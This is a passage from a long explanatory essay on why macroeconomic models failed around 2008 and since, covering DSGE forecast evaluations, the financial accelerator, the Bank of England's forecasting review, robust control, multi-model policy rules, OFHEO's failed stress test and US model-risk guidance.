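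Servaas Storm, a Dutch economist, rejects the compromise and has called on macroeconomists to abandon DSGE models because he considers their defects beyond repair. He and Blanchard agree about many of the defects, but they disagree about whether the banking sectors added since 2008 have made the models better or only more complicated.

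## What does the forecasting record show, before and after the repairs?

Forecasts offer some evidence on that disagreement. Economists can run old and new versions of a model on the data available at the time and compare the forecasts with what happened next.

### The calm years before 2008

Central banks took the Smets-Wouters DSGE model seriously partly because it forecast at least as well as purely statistical methods. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) examines how good that performance was. For each date from January 1992 to December 2004 on which Federal Reserve staff completed their own forecast, called the Greenbook, Edge and Gürkaynak re-estimated the 2007 version of the model. They used only the figures available at the time, because statistical agencies often revise their figures later. They did the same with a statistical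 method that predicts seven economic series from their recent values, without any theory of how people behave.

By the usual standard the DSGE model won. Its typical errors were smaller than those of the other two methods, except that the staff were better at predicting inflation over very short horizons. But Edge and Gürkaynak also checked how closely the forecasts tracked reality, by fitting the line

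actual = a + b × forecast + error

For a good forecast, a is 0, b is 1 and the errors are small. Each forecast accounted for this share of the variation in what happened:

| | DSGE model | Federal Reserve staff | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 13% | 48% | 17% |
| Inflation, next quarter | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Inflation, three quarters later | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Growth, current quarter | 8% | 13% | 0% |
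| Growth, next quarter | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Growth, three quarters later | 8% | 0% | 1% |

These are terrible forecasts. For inflation a little over a year ahead, the DSGE model's 95 percent range was 3.6 percentage points wide, so a forecast of 2 percent meant anything from about 0.2 to 3.8. Predicting the period's average every time would have worked about as well as any of the three methods, and often better. (That comparison is a bit unfair, because nobody in 1992 knew what the average would turn out to be. The models' growth forecasts also suffered from sudden spikes in the official population figures, which Edge and Gürkaynak noticed only after the computing was finished.)

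Edge and Gürkaynak don't treat the poor forecasts as evidence against the model, because inflation in those years moved much like random noise around a constant, which left very little to predict. A New Keynesian model can explain this pattern. If a central bank reacts strongly whenever it expects inflation to rise, it removes the predictable changes and leaves only the surprises. But someone who believed that inflation was just a constant plus noise, with no economics behind it, would expect the same poor forecasts. Forecasts from a calm period therefore can't distinguish a good model from a bad one, and the record that had impressed central banks was weak evidence that the model was right.

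Edge and Gürkaynak then extended the test to early 2010. Because the Greenbook stays secret for five years, they used the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters instead. A year ahead, the model and the survey gave similar forecasts, and both missed first the recession and then its severity. Unlike the model's forecasts, the survey's improved as each quarter approached, because forecasters read the news and the monthly figures. The model also predicted interest rates far below zero, because its equations set no lower limit on them.

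They expected the next generation of models to include a financial sector and a floor under interest rates, and to better explain the recession that had prompted those changes. They wrote that the real test would be to explain the first business cycle after that.

### How falling asset values deepen a recession

The best-known addition was the *financial accelerator*, which Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist had published in 1999. It relies on the fact that lenders charge more when borrowers have less of their own money at stake, because such borrowers are more likely to default. The mechanism works as follows:

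1. The value of firms' buildings and machinery falls.
2. Firms' debts stay the same, so their own wealth falls by a larger percentage than their assets.
3. Lenders see weaker borrowers and raise the *spread*, the extra interest they charge above the safe rate.
4. Firms cancel projects that no longer cover the cost of borrowing, so investment falls.
5. With fewer buyers for buildings and machinery, their value falls again.

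Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 60, so its owners' stake is 40 (the numbers are invented). A 10 percent fall in asset values cuts that stake to 30, a loss of 25 percent. The ratio of assets to the stake rises from 2.5 to 3, an increase of 20 percent. If lenders add half a percentage point of interest for every 10 percent rise in this ratio, the firm pays a full point more. If investment then falls and lowers asset values by another 2 percent, the stake drops to 28.2, the ratio rises to about 3.13, and lenders add roughly another 0.2 points. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the process dies out, which makes a recession deeper but doesn't produce the sudden collapse of a bank run.

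Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, put this mechanism into the Smets-Wouters model. Leaving out one shock that was already in the model, their equation for the expected spread is

spreadₜ = ζ (qₜ + kₜ − nₜ) + σₜ

Here q is the price of capital, k is the amount of capital and n is the borrowers' own wealth, all as percentage deviations from normal. ζ measures how strongly lenders react to indebtedness, and σ is a shock that makes borrowers' projects riskier. If ζ and σ are both zero, the model reduces to the original one, in which credit conditions don't depend on how much anyone owes.

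### Running the models again on 2008

Del Negro and Schorfheide compared three versions of the model at three moments in the crisis, again using only data available at the time. The first had no financial frictions. The second included them and used data on the spread between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and US government bonds. The third added the spread and the Federal Reserve's interest rate for the latest quarter, for which official output figures had not yet appeared.

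The results for January 10, 2009, four months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, are the most striking:

| Forecast of US growth in the last quarter of 2008 | Percent, not annualized |
|---|---|
| No financial frictions | +0.5 |
| Financial frictions | 0 |
| Financial frictions and the latest spreads | about −1.3 |
| Blue Chip survey | about −1.3 |
| What happened | about −1.7 |

The original model predicted ordinary growth during the worst quarter of the crisis. The repaired model, given current data, matched professional forecasters who had been following months of alarming news. Del Negro and Schorfheide call this "a significant achievement", but in a blog post about the same results, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide call it a small one. The second description seems more accurate, because the quarter being forecast had ended ten days earlier.

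Most of the improvement came from the latest financial data. Adding the frictions and the older spread data moved the forecast by half a point, and adding the latest data moved it by another 1.3. The mechanism still matters because it connects the spread to investment and output. But a model that predicts a slump only after panic has shown up in bond prices gives little advance warning.

The earlier dates confirm this. In July 2008, the versions with frictions predicted roughly zero growth for the last quarter of the year. Unlike the survey and the original model, they didn't predict a strong rebound in 2009, and they gave bad outcomes enough probability that the actual result fell only just outside their 90 percent range. Those forecasts would have been useful, but in October 2007 all three versions missed the collapse, and the outcome lay outside the 90 percent range of each. In a 2015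 paper with Marc Giannoni, the same economists found that a model of this kind predicted both a sharp contraction and only a modest fall in inflation, again using data from after the panic had started, in this case financial data from late 2008.

Economists knew about the financial accelerator but neglected it. That explains part of the forecasting failure, mainly why they didn't see how bad things would get once credit markets were in trouble. It explains much less about why they didn't see the trouble coming. Predicting that would have required things a financial accelerator doesn't provide, such as an account of how runs start and data on what shadow banks owed. Neglect is the easier problem to fix because the missing component has already been published.

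The original model could still account for the recession afterwards, in a way. Del Negro and Schorfheide used a version without frictions to estimate which shocks had caused it. The main ones were a shock to how households discount the future and a shock to how efficiently savings become capital. The researchers interpret both as stand-ins for financial trouble. The model also needed shocks from unexpectedly tight monetary policy, because its interest-rate rule implied rates below zero, while actual rates stopped just above zero. A model with enough unexplained shocks can fit almost any history, which is one reason fitting the past is a weaker test than forecasting.

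Even a test with data from the time relies on hindsight, because Del Negro and Schorfheide knew which mechanism to add. In 2006, a modeller worried about the next recession had no obvious reason to choose credit over an oil shock, a collapse of the dollar or a dozen other things. The test shows that adding credit would have helped, but not whether anyone would have chosen to add it beforehand.

*Dynamic Prediction Pools*, a later paper by Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, partly answers this objection by keeping both models and weighting each by its recent performance. In forecasts from 1992 to 2011, the model with financial frictions did better in periods of financial distress and worse in quiet ones, which, they suggest, may partly explain why macroeconomists neglected it. But its weight stayed well above zero even in quiet periods, and they report that this weight rose before Lehman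 failed. A forecaster using this method would not have needed to know in advance that credit was the problem, but somebody would still have had to include the friction model in the pool. The method therefore protects only against neglecting mechanisms that are already known.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The first business cycle after the repairs began with a pandemic. Inflation then rose much further than central banks had predicted. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5 percent the following spring, but it passed 11 percent in October 2022. The Bank could not have been expected to foresee Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But according to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, the Bank seriously underestimated what the resulting energy crisis would do to inflation, and it probably relied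 too heavily on *anchored expectations*, the idea that households and firms would keep believing that inflation would return to target.

The Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, whose 1999 paper had supplied the best-known repair, to review the Bank's forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of six other central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. The Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate, but those of the other central banks and other British forecasters had worsened to a comparable degree. Bernanke concluded that the errors came mainly from global shocks (the pandemic, energy prices and broken supply chains) and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

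This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't fully support it, because central banks that share a mistaken assumption will also make large, similar errors. Bernanke allows for this, saying that any deficiencies in method were characteristic of central banks in general. Edge and Gürkaynak found the same problem in the earlier record, where the model looked good because the other forecasts were just as bad.

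The most serious problems Bernanke found at the Bank were in its staff's tools. Some of the software was out of date, and the main economic model, a DSGE called COMPASS, had "significant shortcomings". Years of makeshift fixes had left the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to explore alternative scenarios or learn from their errors. They usually built each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, and used their own judgement to compensate for problems in the models. Bernanke warned that both habits could make the Bank slower to recognise that the economy had changed.

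Because of all that judgement, the inflation errors are not a clean test of COMPASS or of any other repaired model. But the review does suggest that the earlier repairs could help only so much, since a better account of banks does little to explain what happens when gas becomes scarce. Bernanke's checklist for a new framework includes a detailed energy sector, more attention to supply, and wages and prices that respond to each other. It also includes a model of inflation expectations that is based on evidence and doesn't assume that long-term expectations always stay anchored. Bernanke adds that the existing framework already had some of these features, but much of the list seems to address what had just gone wrong, as the additions made after 2008 did.

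Bernanke's advice on uncertainty depends less on guessing the next shock. He recommended that the Bank regularly prepare alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast and publish some of them. A scenario might show what would happen under a different interest-rate policy, after an unexpected change in energy prices, or if one of the policymakers' main beliefs about the economy were wrong. Staff could also use scenarios to work out how much of a past forecast error came from judgement and how much from assumptions about things outside the model.

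When the Bernanke review appeared in April 2024, the Bank of England accepted all 12 of its recommendations (Bank of England, 2024). In January 2026, the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examined its past errors, as Bernanke had proposed. The Bank's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) came with data for both a main projection and scenarios. In April, with energy prices uncertain because of the Iran war, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of 2026 and then fell to slightly below 2 percent. Policymakers voted 8 to 1 to leave interest rates at 3.75 percent, according to the April report.

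The single forecast soon returned. In a June speech, *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the rate-setting committee, argued that it would remain central to the committee's work, and the July report again contained a main projection, along with scenarios and model-based simulations of policy. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely and also found extensive discussion of matters the review had left alone, such as whether the committee should publish its preferred path of interest rates.

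Scenarios make it harder to forget that a forecast may be wrong, but they don't add a mechanism that the model lacks. The reassuring housing simulations that Mishkin presented in 2007 were scenarios too. In the mildest of the Bank's three scenarios, the forecasters assumed that weak demand and a fairly short energy shock would prevent *second-round effects*, in which higher energy prices feed into wages and other prices. Those effects depend partly on people's expectations, which are the part of the economy these models handle worst.

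### Why crises are still so hard to compute

The other large repair replaced the representative household with many households that differ in income and wealth. But these models usually still assume rational expectations, and Moll argues that this assumption has largely kept economists from using them to study financial crises.

When households differ, anyone who wants to predict interest rates has to forecast everyone else's wealth, which no real borrower does before taking out a mortgage. Modeling a single household was so convenient because it avoided this obstacle.

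Borrowers with rational expectations need more than this year's interest rate to predict next year's, which makes forecasting much harder. Two economies can have the same rate today but quite different amounts of household debt, so their rates will probably diverge. A rational forecaster takes that debt into account, along with all other relevant information.

This makes the calculation enormous. In a simple model with one household, the modeller has to find the best plan for every combination of capital and productivity. If each can take 100 values, that makes 10,000 cases. With many households, Moll sorts the population into, say, 100,000 groups and records the share of people in each. Even if each share could take only two values, the number of combinations would have more than 30,000 digits. Mathematicians call the general version of this problem the Master equation, nicknamed the Monster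 equation.

Economists have ways around this problem. The most common are to assume that after one surprise everybody knows the future path of prices, or to use a linear approximation, which has much the same effect because households then behave as if average future prices were certain. Neither can handle important features of a crisis, such as thresholds or people's fear of a crash that may not come. A third method lets households forecast prices from a few summary figures, such as average wealth. This is far easier to compute, but Moll doubts that anyone forecasts interest rates that way either. A few recent papers do model both financial crises and differences between households, though Moll says they remain highly stylized because they are so hard to compute.

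Moll's solution is to let the people in the model forecast prices directly, as people do. He doesn't say how they should do it ("I only know the problem, not the solution!") but sets three criteria for any replacement:

- It must make the model easier to solve. This excludes several popular theories of irrational expectations, which start from the rational forecast and then distort it. The modeller still has to compute the rational forecast first.
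- It must agree with the evidence on what people expect. Surveys show, for example, that people disagree widely about the future, whereas under rational expectations everyone holds the same beliefs.
- Beliefs must respond to what happens in the model, including changes of policy. In familiar conditions they should be roughly right, but in a new situation, such as a pandemic, they may be further off.

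The second and third criteria are in tension. Modellers could satisfy the second by putting survey answers straight into the model, but those answers describe what people expected under the old policy. Using them to judge a new one would repeat the mistake Lucas identified in 1976. Moll therefore thinks the obvious approach is to model people who learn, revising their forecasting rules as they see new prices. He discusses two ways to do this. In one, people keep re-estimating a simple statistical rule, as an economist might. The other is reinforcement learning, a computer science method in which a decision-maker learns from experience how valuable different situations are, without first knowing how the world works.

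## How do economists guard against relying on a wrong model?

Whatever replaces rational expectations will also be false in some respects, and central banks have to set interest rates in the meantime. Economists have therefore looked for ways to make tolerable decisions with a wrong model. They can choose a policy that still works acceptably if their model is somewhat wrong (robust control), test one policy in several rival models, put banks through stress tests, or have independent staff check the models that banks use. All four methods are older than the 2008 crisis, but regulators widely adopted the last two only after it.

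### Robust control

A model is *misspecified* if the possibilities it allows for do not include the truth. A policymaker can suspect this without knowing what is wrong, and then has no better model to switch to. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a technique from engineering for this situation. The policymaker keeps the trusted model but looks for a decision that works well for a whole set of models surrounding it, as Hansen and Sargent explain in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*. In symbols, the policymaker picks the act with the highest value of

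min over Q of { Σ Q(o) U(o) + θ Σ Q(o) log[Q(o)/P(o)] }

Here P(o) is the probability the trusted model gives to outcome o of the act, and Q(o) is the probability some alternative gives to it. The first sum is the act's expected utility if the alternative is right. The second sum measures how far the alternative departs from the trusted model and is zero when the two agree.

We can imagine an opponent who chooses Q to make the total as low as possible. Without the second sum, the opponent would put all the probability on the worst outcome. The penalty θ (theta) raises the total when Q departs from the trusted model, so the higher θ is, the closer the opponent's Q stays to that model.

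The opponent stops when shifting a little more probability from one outcome to another no longer lowers the total. At that point U(o) + θ log[Q(o)/P(o)] is the same for every outcome, and rearranging gives

Q(o) ∝ P(o) × exp(−U(o)/θ)

The opponent multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The value of the act is −θ log Σ P(o) exp(−U(o)/θ).

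Suppose, with invented numbers in units of utility, that act A yields 10 with probability 0.95 and −40 with probability 0.05, while act B yields 6 for certain. An expected-utility maximizer picks A, which is worth 7.5 on average. If θ is 20, the opponent multiplies the 0.95 by exp(−0.5), which gives 0.576, and the 0.05 by exp(2), which gives 0.369. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights give the loss a probability of 39 percent. A would then yield −9.5 on average, and the penalty adds back about 10.6, so A is worth 1.1. B is still worth 6 because its outcome is certain, so the cautious decision-maker picks B. If θ is 200, the opponent can hardly change the probabilities, and the decision-maker picks A again.

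| θ | Value of A | Weight on the disaster | Better act | Chance of mistaking this weight for 5%, or the reverse, after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 39% | B | 2% |
| 53 | 6.0 | 12% | tie | 28% |
| 200 | 7.2 | 6% | A | 45% |
| infinite | 7.5 | 5% | A | 50% |

In the bottom row, the decision-maker trusts the model completely, which is why Giordani and Söderlind (2004) can describe the method as including rational expectations as a special case.

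The result depends on θ, which the formula doesn't supply. Hansen and Sargent's main suggestion is to ask how easily someone could use data to distinguish the worst-case model from the trusted one. They call the chance of picking the wrong one of the two a *detection error probability*, and the last column of the table gives it for someone who has seen act A's gamble 20 times. A θ of 20 looks too cautious by this standard, because 20 trials would almost certainly have revealed a disaster rate of 39 percent. But a rate of 12 percent is easy to confuse with 5 percent, so a person who has seen only 20 trials has a reasonable case for refusing the gamble. After 100 trials, the chance of confusing those two rates drops to about 10 percent, and the case for refusing is weaker.

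This answer is attractive because it ties the degree of caution to how much economists don't know. It also implies a lot of caution about financial crises, which are too rare for the data to rule out many alternative models.

Asset prices can also help economists choose θ, by indicating how much investors worry that their model is misspecified. Savings data alone can't reveal this, because a household that saves out of distrust for its model may save exactly as much as a more patient household that trusts it. The QuantEcon lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* shows that a fairly small worst-case shift in average outcomes translates almost one for one into the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. But this approach estimates how much robustness investors seem to want, and a central bank might reasonably want more or less.

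It's also unclear whether a θ chosen for one decision suits another, which Hansen and Miao (2018) call an important issue in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*. If all the payoffs in the example are divided by ten, A pays 1 or −4 and B pays 0.6. A decision-maker with a θ of 20 now stops worrying about the probabilities and takes A, even though the probabilities are just as doubtful as before. This happens because dividing the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying θ by ten.

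In a macroeconomic model, the decision-maker faces an imaginary opponent every period, which helps economists find where a policy is fragile. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* writes the problem as a game in which the policymaker picks a policy and the opponent distorts the shocks that hit the economy, subject to a penalty proportional to θ times the square of the distortion. The distortions can depend on the state of the economy, so they can represent many kinds of error in the equations, such as underestimating how slowly inflation fades.

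The method cannot guard against an outcome that the trusted model leaves out, because the opponent multiplies the model's probabilities, and any multiple of zero is zero. If the trusted model had left out the −40, A would be worth 10 at every θ, and no amount of caution would favour B. A central bank that applied robust control to the three-equation model would prepare for larger or more persistent shocks to spending and inflation, but not for a bank run, because the model does not include banks.

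Even among models without banks, the true model may not be close to the one economists trust. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin, 2003) reports that interest-rate rules designed to withstand small errors around one model can perform very poorly when economists disagree about something basic, such as how people form expectations or how long inflation lasts. This finding is serious because economists do disagree about those things. They have used robust control to explain asset prices and design policy rules, but these uses are much weaker evidence for it than a record of protecting people from mistakes would be.

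*Risk ambiguity and misspecification*, a later paper by Hansen and Sargent, distinguishes doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is. The obvious way to handle the first kind of doubt is to test the policy in all of the models, while robust control was designed for the second.

### Trying one policy in several models

*The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) guards against relying on a wrong model by testing policy rules in five models of the US economy. One consists of the spending and inflation equations of the basic New Keynesian model. The other four are larger and fitted to postwar US data: the Federal Reserve's own model, one by Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore, one by Athanasios Orphanides and Volker Wieland, and one by John Taylor.

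The four fitted models disagree a good deal. After a surprise rise in interest rates, inflation responds most after three quarters in one model and after nine in another. Inflation is highly persistent in two of the models and much less so in the other two. But almost all of these patterns lie within the margin of error of the same US data, so a central bank can't just pick the model that fits best.

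For each model, Levin and colleagues looked for the interest-rate rule that minimizes

loss = variance of inflation + λ × variance of the output gap

without making interest rates swing more than they had in practice. The number λ expresses how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation. They then ran each rule in the other four models, as if the central bank had trusted the wrong one. For λ = 1/3, the table gives the extra loss in percent, compared with a simple rule designed for the model in which the economy actually runs:

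| Rule designed for | Basic New Keynesian | Fuhrer-Moore | Federal Reserve | Orphanides-Wieland | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic New Keynesian | – | 174 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Fuhrer-Moore | 831 | – | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Federal Reserve | 85 | 6 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Orphanides-Wieland | 81 | 27 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Taylor | 10 | 22 | 17 | 20 | – |
| All five on average | 19 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 1 |

The 831 means that the loss is more than nine times as large as it needs to be. This is probably because the rule designed for the Fuhrer-Moore model reacts to a forecast of output a year ahead. Slumps last a long time in that model, so the forecast is a good guide to how deep the current slump is. In the basic New Keynesian model, most of the effect of a spending shock fades within a year, so the forecast is close to normal even in a deep slump, and the central bank hardly reacts.

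If the policymaker cares more about output (λ of 1 or 3), the Fuhrer-Moore rule does something worse in the basic model. It allows multiple equilibria, which means that output and inflation can swing about merely because people expect them to. Levin and colleagues checked ten rules from earlier research for this problem, half of them the work of analysts at the central banks of Canada, England and Australia. Only two of the ten gave a single equilibrium in all five models. A rule similar to the one in the Bank of Canada's main model allowed multiple equilibria in four of the five. (The Bank of Canada used its rule as a rough benchmark, not as the sole guide to policy.)

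The bottom row of the table is more encouraging. It shows the rule that Levin and colleagues chose because it had the lowest average loss across all five models. In each model, this rule does at most 19 percent worse than a rule made for that model. Economists can therefore guard against picking the wrong model without losing much performance, at least if one of the five is right. The three economists had found a similar result in the late 1990s with the four fitted models, in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*. Simple rules carried over well from one model to another, while complicated rules, which can be tuned to the quirks of a particular model, usually did badly in the others.

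They rounded the numbers of the averaged rule into a benchmark that a central bank could actually use:

iₜ = iₜ₋₁ + 0.4 (forecast inflation one year ahead − target) + 0.4 yₜ

Under one rule, the central bank starts from last quarter's interest rate and adjusts it by 0.4 points for each point of expected excess inflation and each percent of output gap. For λ = 1/3, the extra loss is at most 16 percent in any model, but for a policymaker who cares only about inflation, it is 278 percent in the basic model and 379 percent in the Orphanides-Wieland model. A rule that reacts to current inflation instead of a forecast can do well in all five models for such a policymaker. So even if a rule is robust to errors about the economy, its performance may depend heavily on the policymaker's goals.

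Whether a rule looks robust also depends on which models are in the set. Taylor and Wieland (2009), in *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, ran a similar test with Taylor's model, the 2005 model of Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans and the 2007 model of Smets and Wouters. All three predicted much the same effects from a surprise change in interest rates, but they implied very different central bank responses to other kinds of shocks. Averaging across the models again made the rules more robust. Rules that adjust interest rates gradually and respond to the growth of output did badly in models other than the one they were designed for, and rules without either feature did better. Levin and colleagues, however, had recommended gradual adjustment as one of the main characteristics of a robust rule.

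These results needn't contradict each other, because the rules differ in other ways too. But a central banker who read only one of the two papers would think the advice was more settled than it was.

Taylor and Wieland used a new archive of models, now known as the Macroeconomic Model Data Base. Before it existed, economists who wanted to compare models had to obtain each one and get it running. In 2012, Volker Wieland and several co-authors described the archive as a common platform where researchers can run many well-known models under the same policy and add their own. They hoped it would make model-building "comparative" instead of "insular". This part of the method spread after the crisis. In 2019, Paul Levine and co-authors applied it to the most obvious omission, financial frictions, by looking for a rule that works in DSGE models with and without them. Their robust rule was more aggressive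 than the best rule for either kind of model. The result depended significantly on the weight given to each model, but a rule that targets the price level, and so makes up for past inflation that was too high or too low, did well throughout.

### Does it mean anything when models agree?

All five models in the 2003 test assume that expectations are rational, that prices or wages adjust slowly in the short run, and that monetary policy has no effect on output in the long run. If one of these assumptions is false in a way that affects how well a rule works, the rule can pass the test in all five models and still fail in the economy.

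Economists can check a result by deriving it from many unrealistic models. Philosophers of science have argued about this practice, which *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) defends. Any economic model contains a claim about what causes what, along with assumptions that are there only to make the mathematics work, such as a convenient formula for transport costs. The model's result might come from the formula rather than the causal claim. If economists get the same result with a different formula, the result is more likely to come from the causal claim. This support is modest, because economists still need data to show that the causal claim is true of any real economy.

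Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that this overstates the value of robustness. Economists only ever vary a few of the false assumptions, often because nobody knows how to solve the model without the others. The models therefore don't provide independent evidence, and their agreement may only reflect the assumptions they share. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova think robustness helps economists discover hypotheses about causes but does not confirm them.

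The monetary policy tests suggest that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova are right about the danger. Levin and colleagues advise central banks not to react to forecasts of inflation more than a year ahead, largely because doing so often leads to multiple equilibria. But they acknowledge that this problem may depend on assuming rational expectations, and may not arise if people learn from experience instead. The advice holds in nearly all of their models, but they can't tell from those models whether it would still hold if economists dropped rational expectations, as Moll and others now want to do.

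Kuorikoski and colleagues are still right that testing a policy in several models teaches something. Fuhrer and Moore's model and the basic New Keynesian model differ mainly in how quickly the economy recovers, and the test shows that this difference can make a policy fail. Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. A policymaker has reason to worry about a policy that does terribly in one credible model, whatever assumptions the models share. If the policy does well in all of them, the policymaker has learned only that the differences between those models don't matter for that policy.

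A longer list of models would help, and central banks have long kept one. *Core models in macroeconomics* (Lehtinen, 2020) reports that most of them use a "suite of models", which are often incompatible, together with judgement. But they can only compare models that somebody has built. One of the five models in the 2003 test was the Federal Reserve's, which was used for the reassuring housing simulations of 2007, and comparing it with the other four could hardly have exposed its errors about banks.

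### Stress tests

A *stress test* estimates how an institution would fare in a deliberately severe scenario. It doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the scenario is, which is a big advantage when nobody trusts the model that would supply the probabilities. Large banks were running such tests on parts of their business well before 2008, and the International Monetary Fund on whole financial systems. The Bank of England's new scenarios, which Bernanke recommended, apply a similar idea to forecasts.

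The United States had also tried using a stress test to decide how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must hold. Capital here means the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The two companies have a public mission, and they buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a test of whether they could survive ten years of severe conditions.

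OFHEO took almost a decade to develop the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When the test came into force in 2002, people called it state of the art. That year Joseph Stiglitz, who later criticized DSGE models, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a paper for a Fannie Mae series that if the two companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, up to June 2008. In September the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

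In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the main part of OFHEO's stress test, which covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, and found that its scenario was too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11 percent, as they had in Texas and neighbouring states in the 1980s, but they fell by 18 percent. Frame and colleagues are forgiving about this, because no national fall of that size was on record and a regulator that required firms to survive any imaginable scenario might do more harm than good. They are more critical of the timing. In OFHEO's scenario, house prices rose slightly for two and a half years before they started to fall, but mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the scenario put little stress on them when they were most vulnerable.

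A worse scenario would not have been enough, however, because the model that predicted defaults from house prices was also wrong. When Frame and colleagues gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates, defaults in the crisis were still four to five times what it predicted. OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In that data, borrowers who put down less than 10 percent of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40 percent. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely.

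Simply re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors in the housing bust. It would also have shown a capital shortage at the end of 2007, three quarters earlier than OFHEO's version, which showed one only in the quarter when the companies failed. With more information about borrowers and local conditions, and with the actual fall in house prices as an input, the warning would have come in late 2006. Nobody could have known in advance how house prices would fall, so the 2007 result is fairer, though it gives much less warning. Frame and colleagues note that if the companies had rushed to raise capital or cut lending, they might have made the crisis worse.

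The test also counted only the mortgages that the companies already had, because OFHEO assumed they would do no new business. Re-estimating the model would not have fixed this. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 left them out and made the companies look safe. Even the improved version of the test implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust with no capital if it had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had considered the problem in 2002 and advised against including new business, because any assumption about future loans would be speculative. But assuming that there would be none was also speculative, and it favoured the companies.

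OFHEO left the model alone for so long partly because changing it was difficult. By law the test had to be public and detailed enough for anyone to reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and every estimated number, and changing any of them required a formal rule-making process. Publication let outsiders criticize the test, but it also let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac see exactly which risks the test would miss, and it turned the test into a compliance exercise. The two companies were also politically powerful. They spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. In 2005 Congress made part of that budget conditional on replacing OFHEO's director, who had been investigating Fannie Mae's accounts.

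Five months after the two companies failed, the Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest US banking organizations. Observers found this one credible, and it reduced uncertainty about which banks were sound. It became the basis for an annual test, starting in 2010, in which large banks have to show that they would keep enough capital through a nine-quarter downturn. A new law soon extended stress testing to all banking organizations with more than $50 billion in assets.

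The 2009 test had two advantages that had little to do with its design. Regulators ran it in the middle of the crisis, when they already knew what kind of disaster to test for. And any bank that fell short and couldn't raise money from investors could get it from the Treasury, which Frame and colleagues consider critical to the test's success. Because that money was available, regulators could safely publish bad results and investors had reason to believe good ones. OFHEO's test had the harder job of warning about a disaster that nobody had seen yet. The annual tests have the same job, so someone still has to think of the right scenario. People keep proposing new ones; Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, wants stress tests to cover markets in which AI agents do much of the trading.

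### Rules for checking banks' models

OFHEO's model was out of date for years, and nobody with the power to change it had a strong reason to. US bank regulators tried to deal with this kind of problem in April 2011. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, covered the models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It had issued narrower guidance on checking models in 2000.)

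The regulators defined *model risk* as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. Even a sound model can cause harm if a bank applies it to a new product or keeps using it after its customers have changed.

Their main remedy was "effective challenge", which means that informed people who don't depend on a model look for its weaknesses and get it changed. They said that this takes three things:

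- **Incentives.** The people who check a model should generally not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes.
- **Competence.** They need enough technical skill to find the faults, and enough knowledge of the business to see which faults matter.
- **Influence.** They need the authority and the backing from senior managers to make others act on what they find.

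OFHEO's test shows why the last of these safeguards is needed. Economists could have found the test's faults, since its equations were public and the mortgage data were for sale. But OFHEO was too weak to force a change that the two powerful companies it regulated would dislike.

The 2011 guidance for US bank supervision describes several ways people fool themselves with models. The people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Checks matter most when times are good, because estimates of risk then drift towards optimism. If staff keep overriding a model and their overrides turn out better, the model probably needs rebuilding. Agreement with a second model counts in a model's favour, but it can give a bank a "false degree of comfort". The guidance also says a bank should look at the risk from all its models together, since several may rely on the same assumption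 and fail at the same time, which is in effect the philosophers' objection to robustness.

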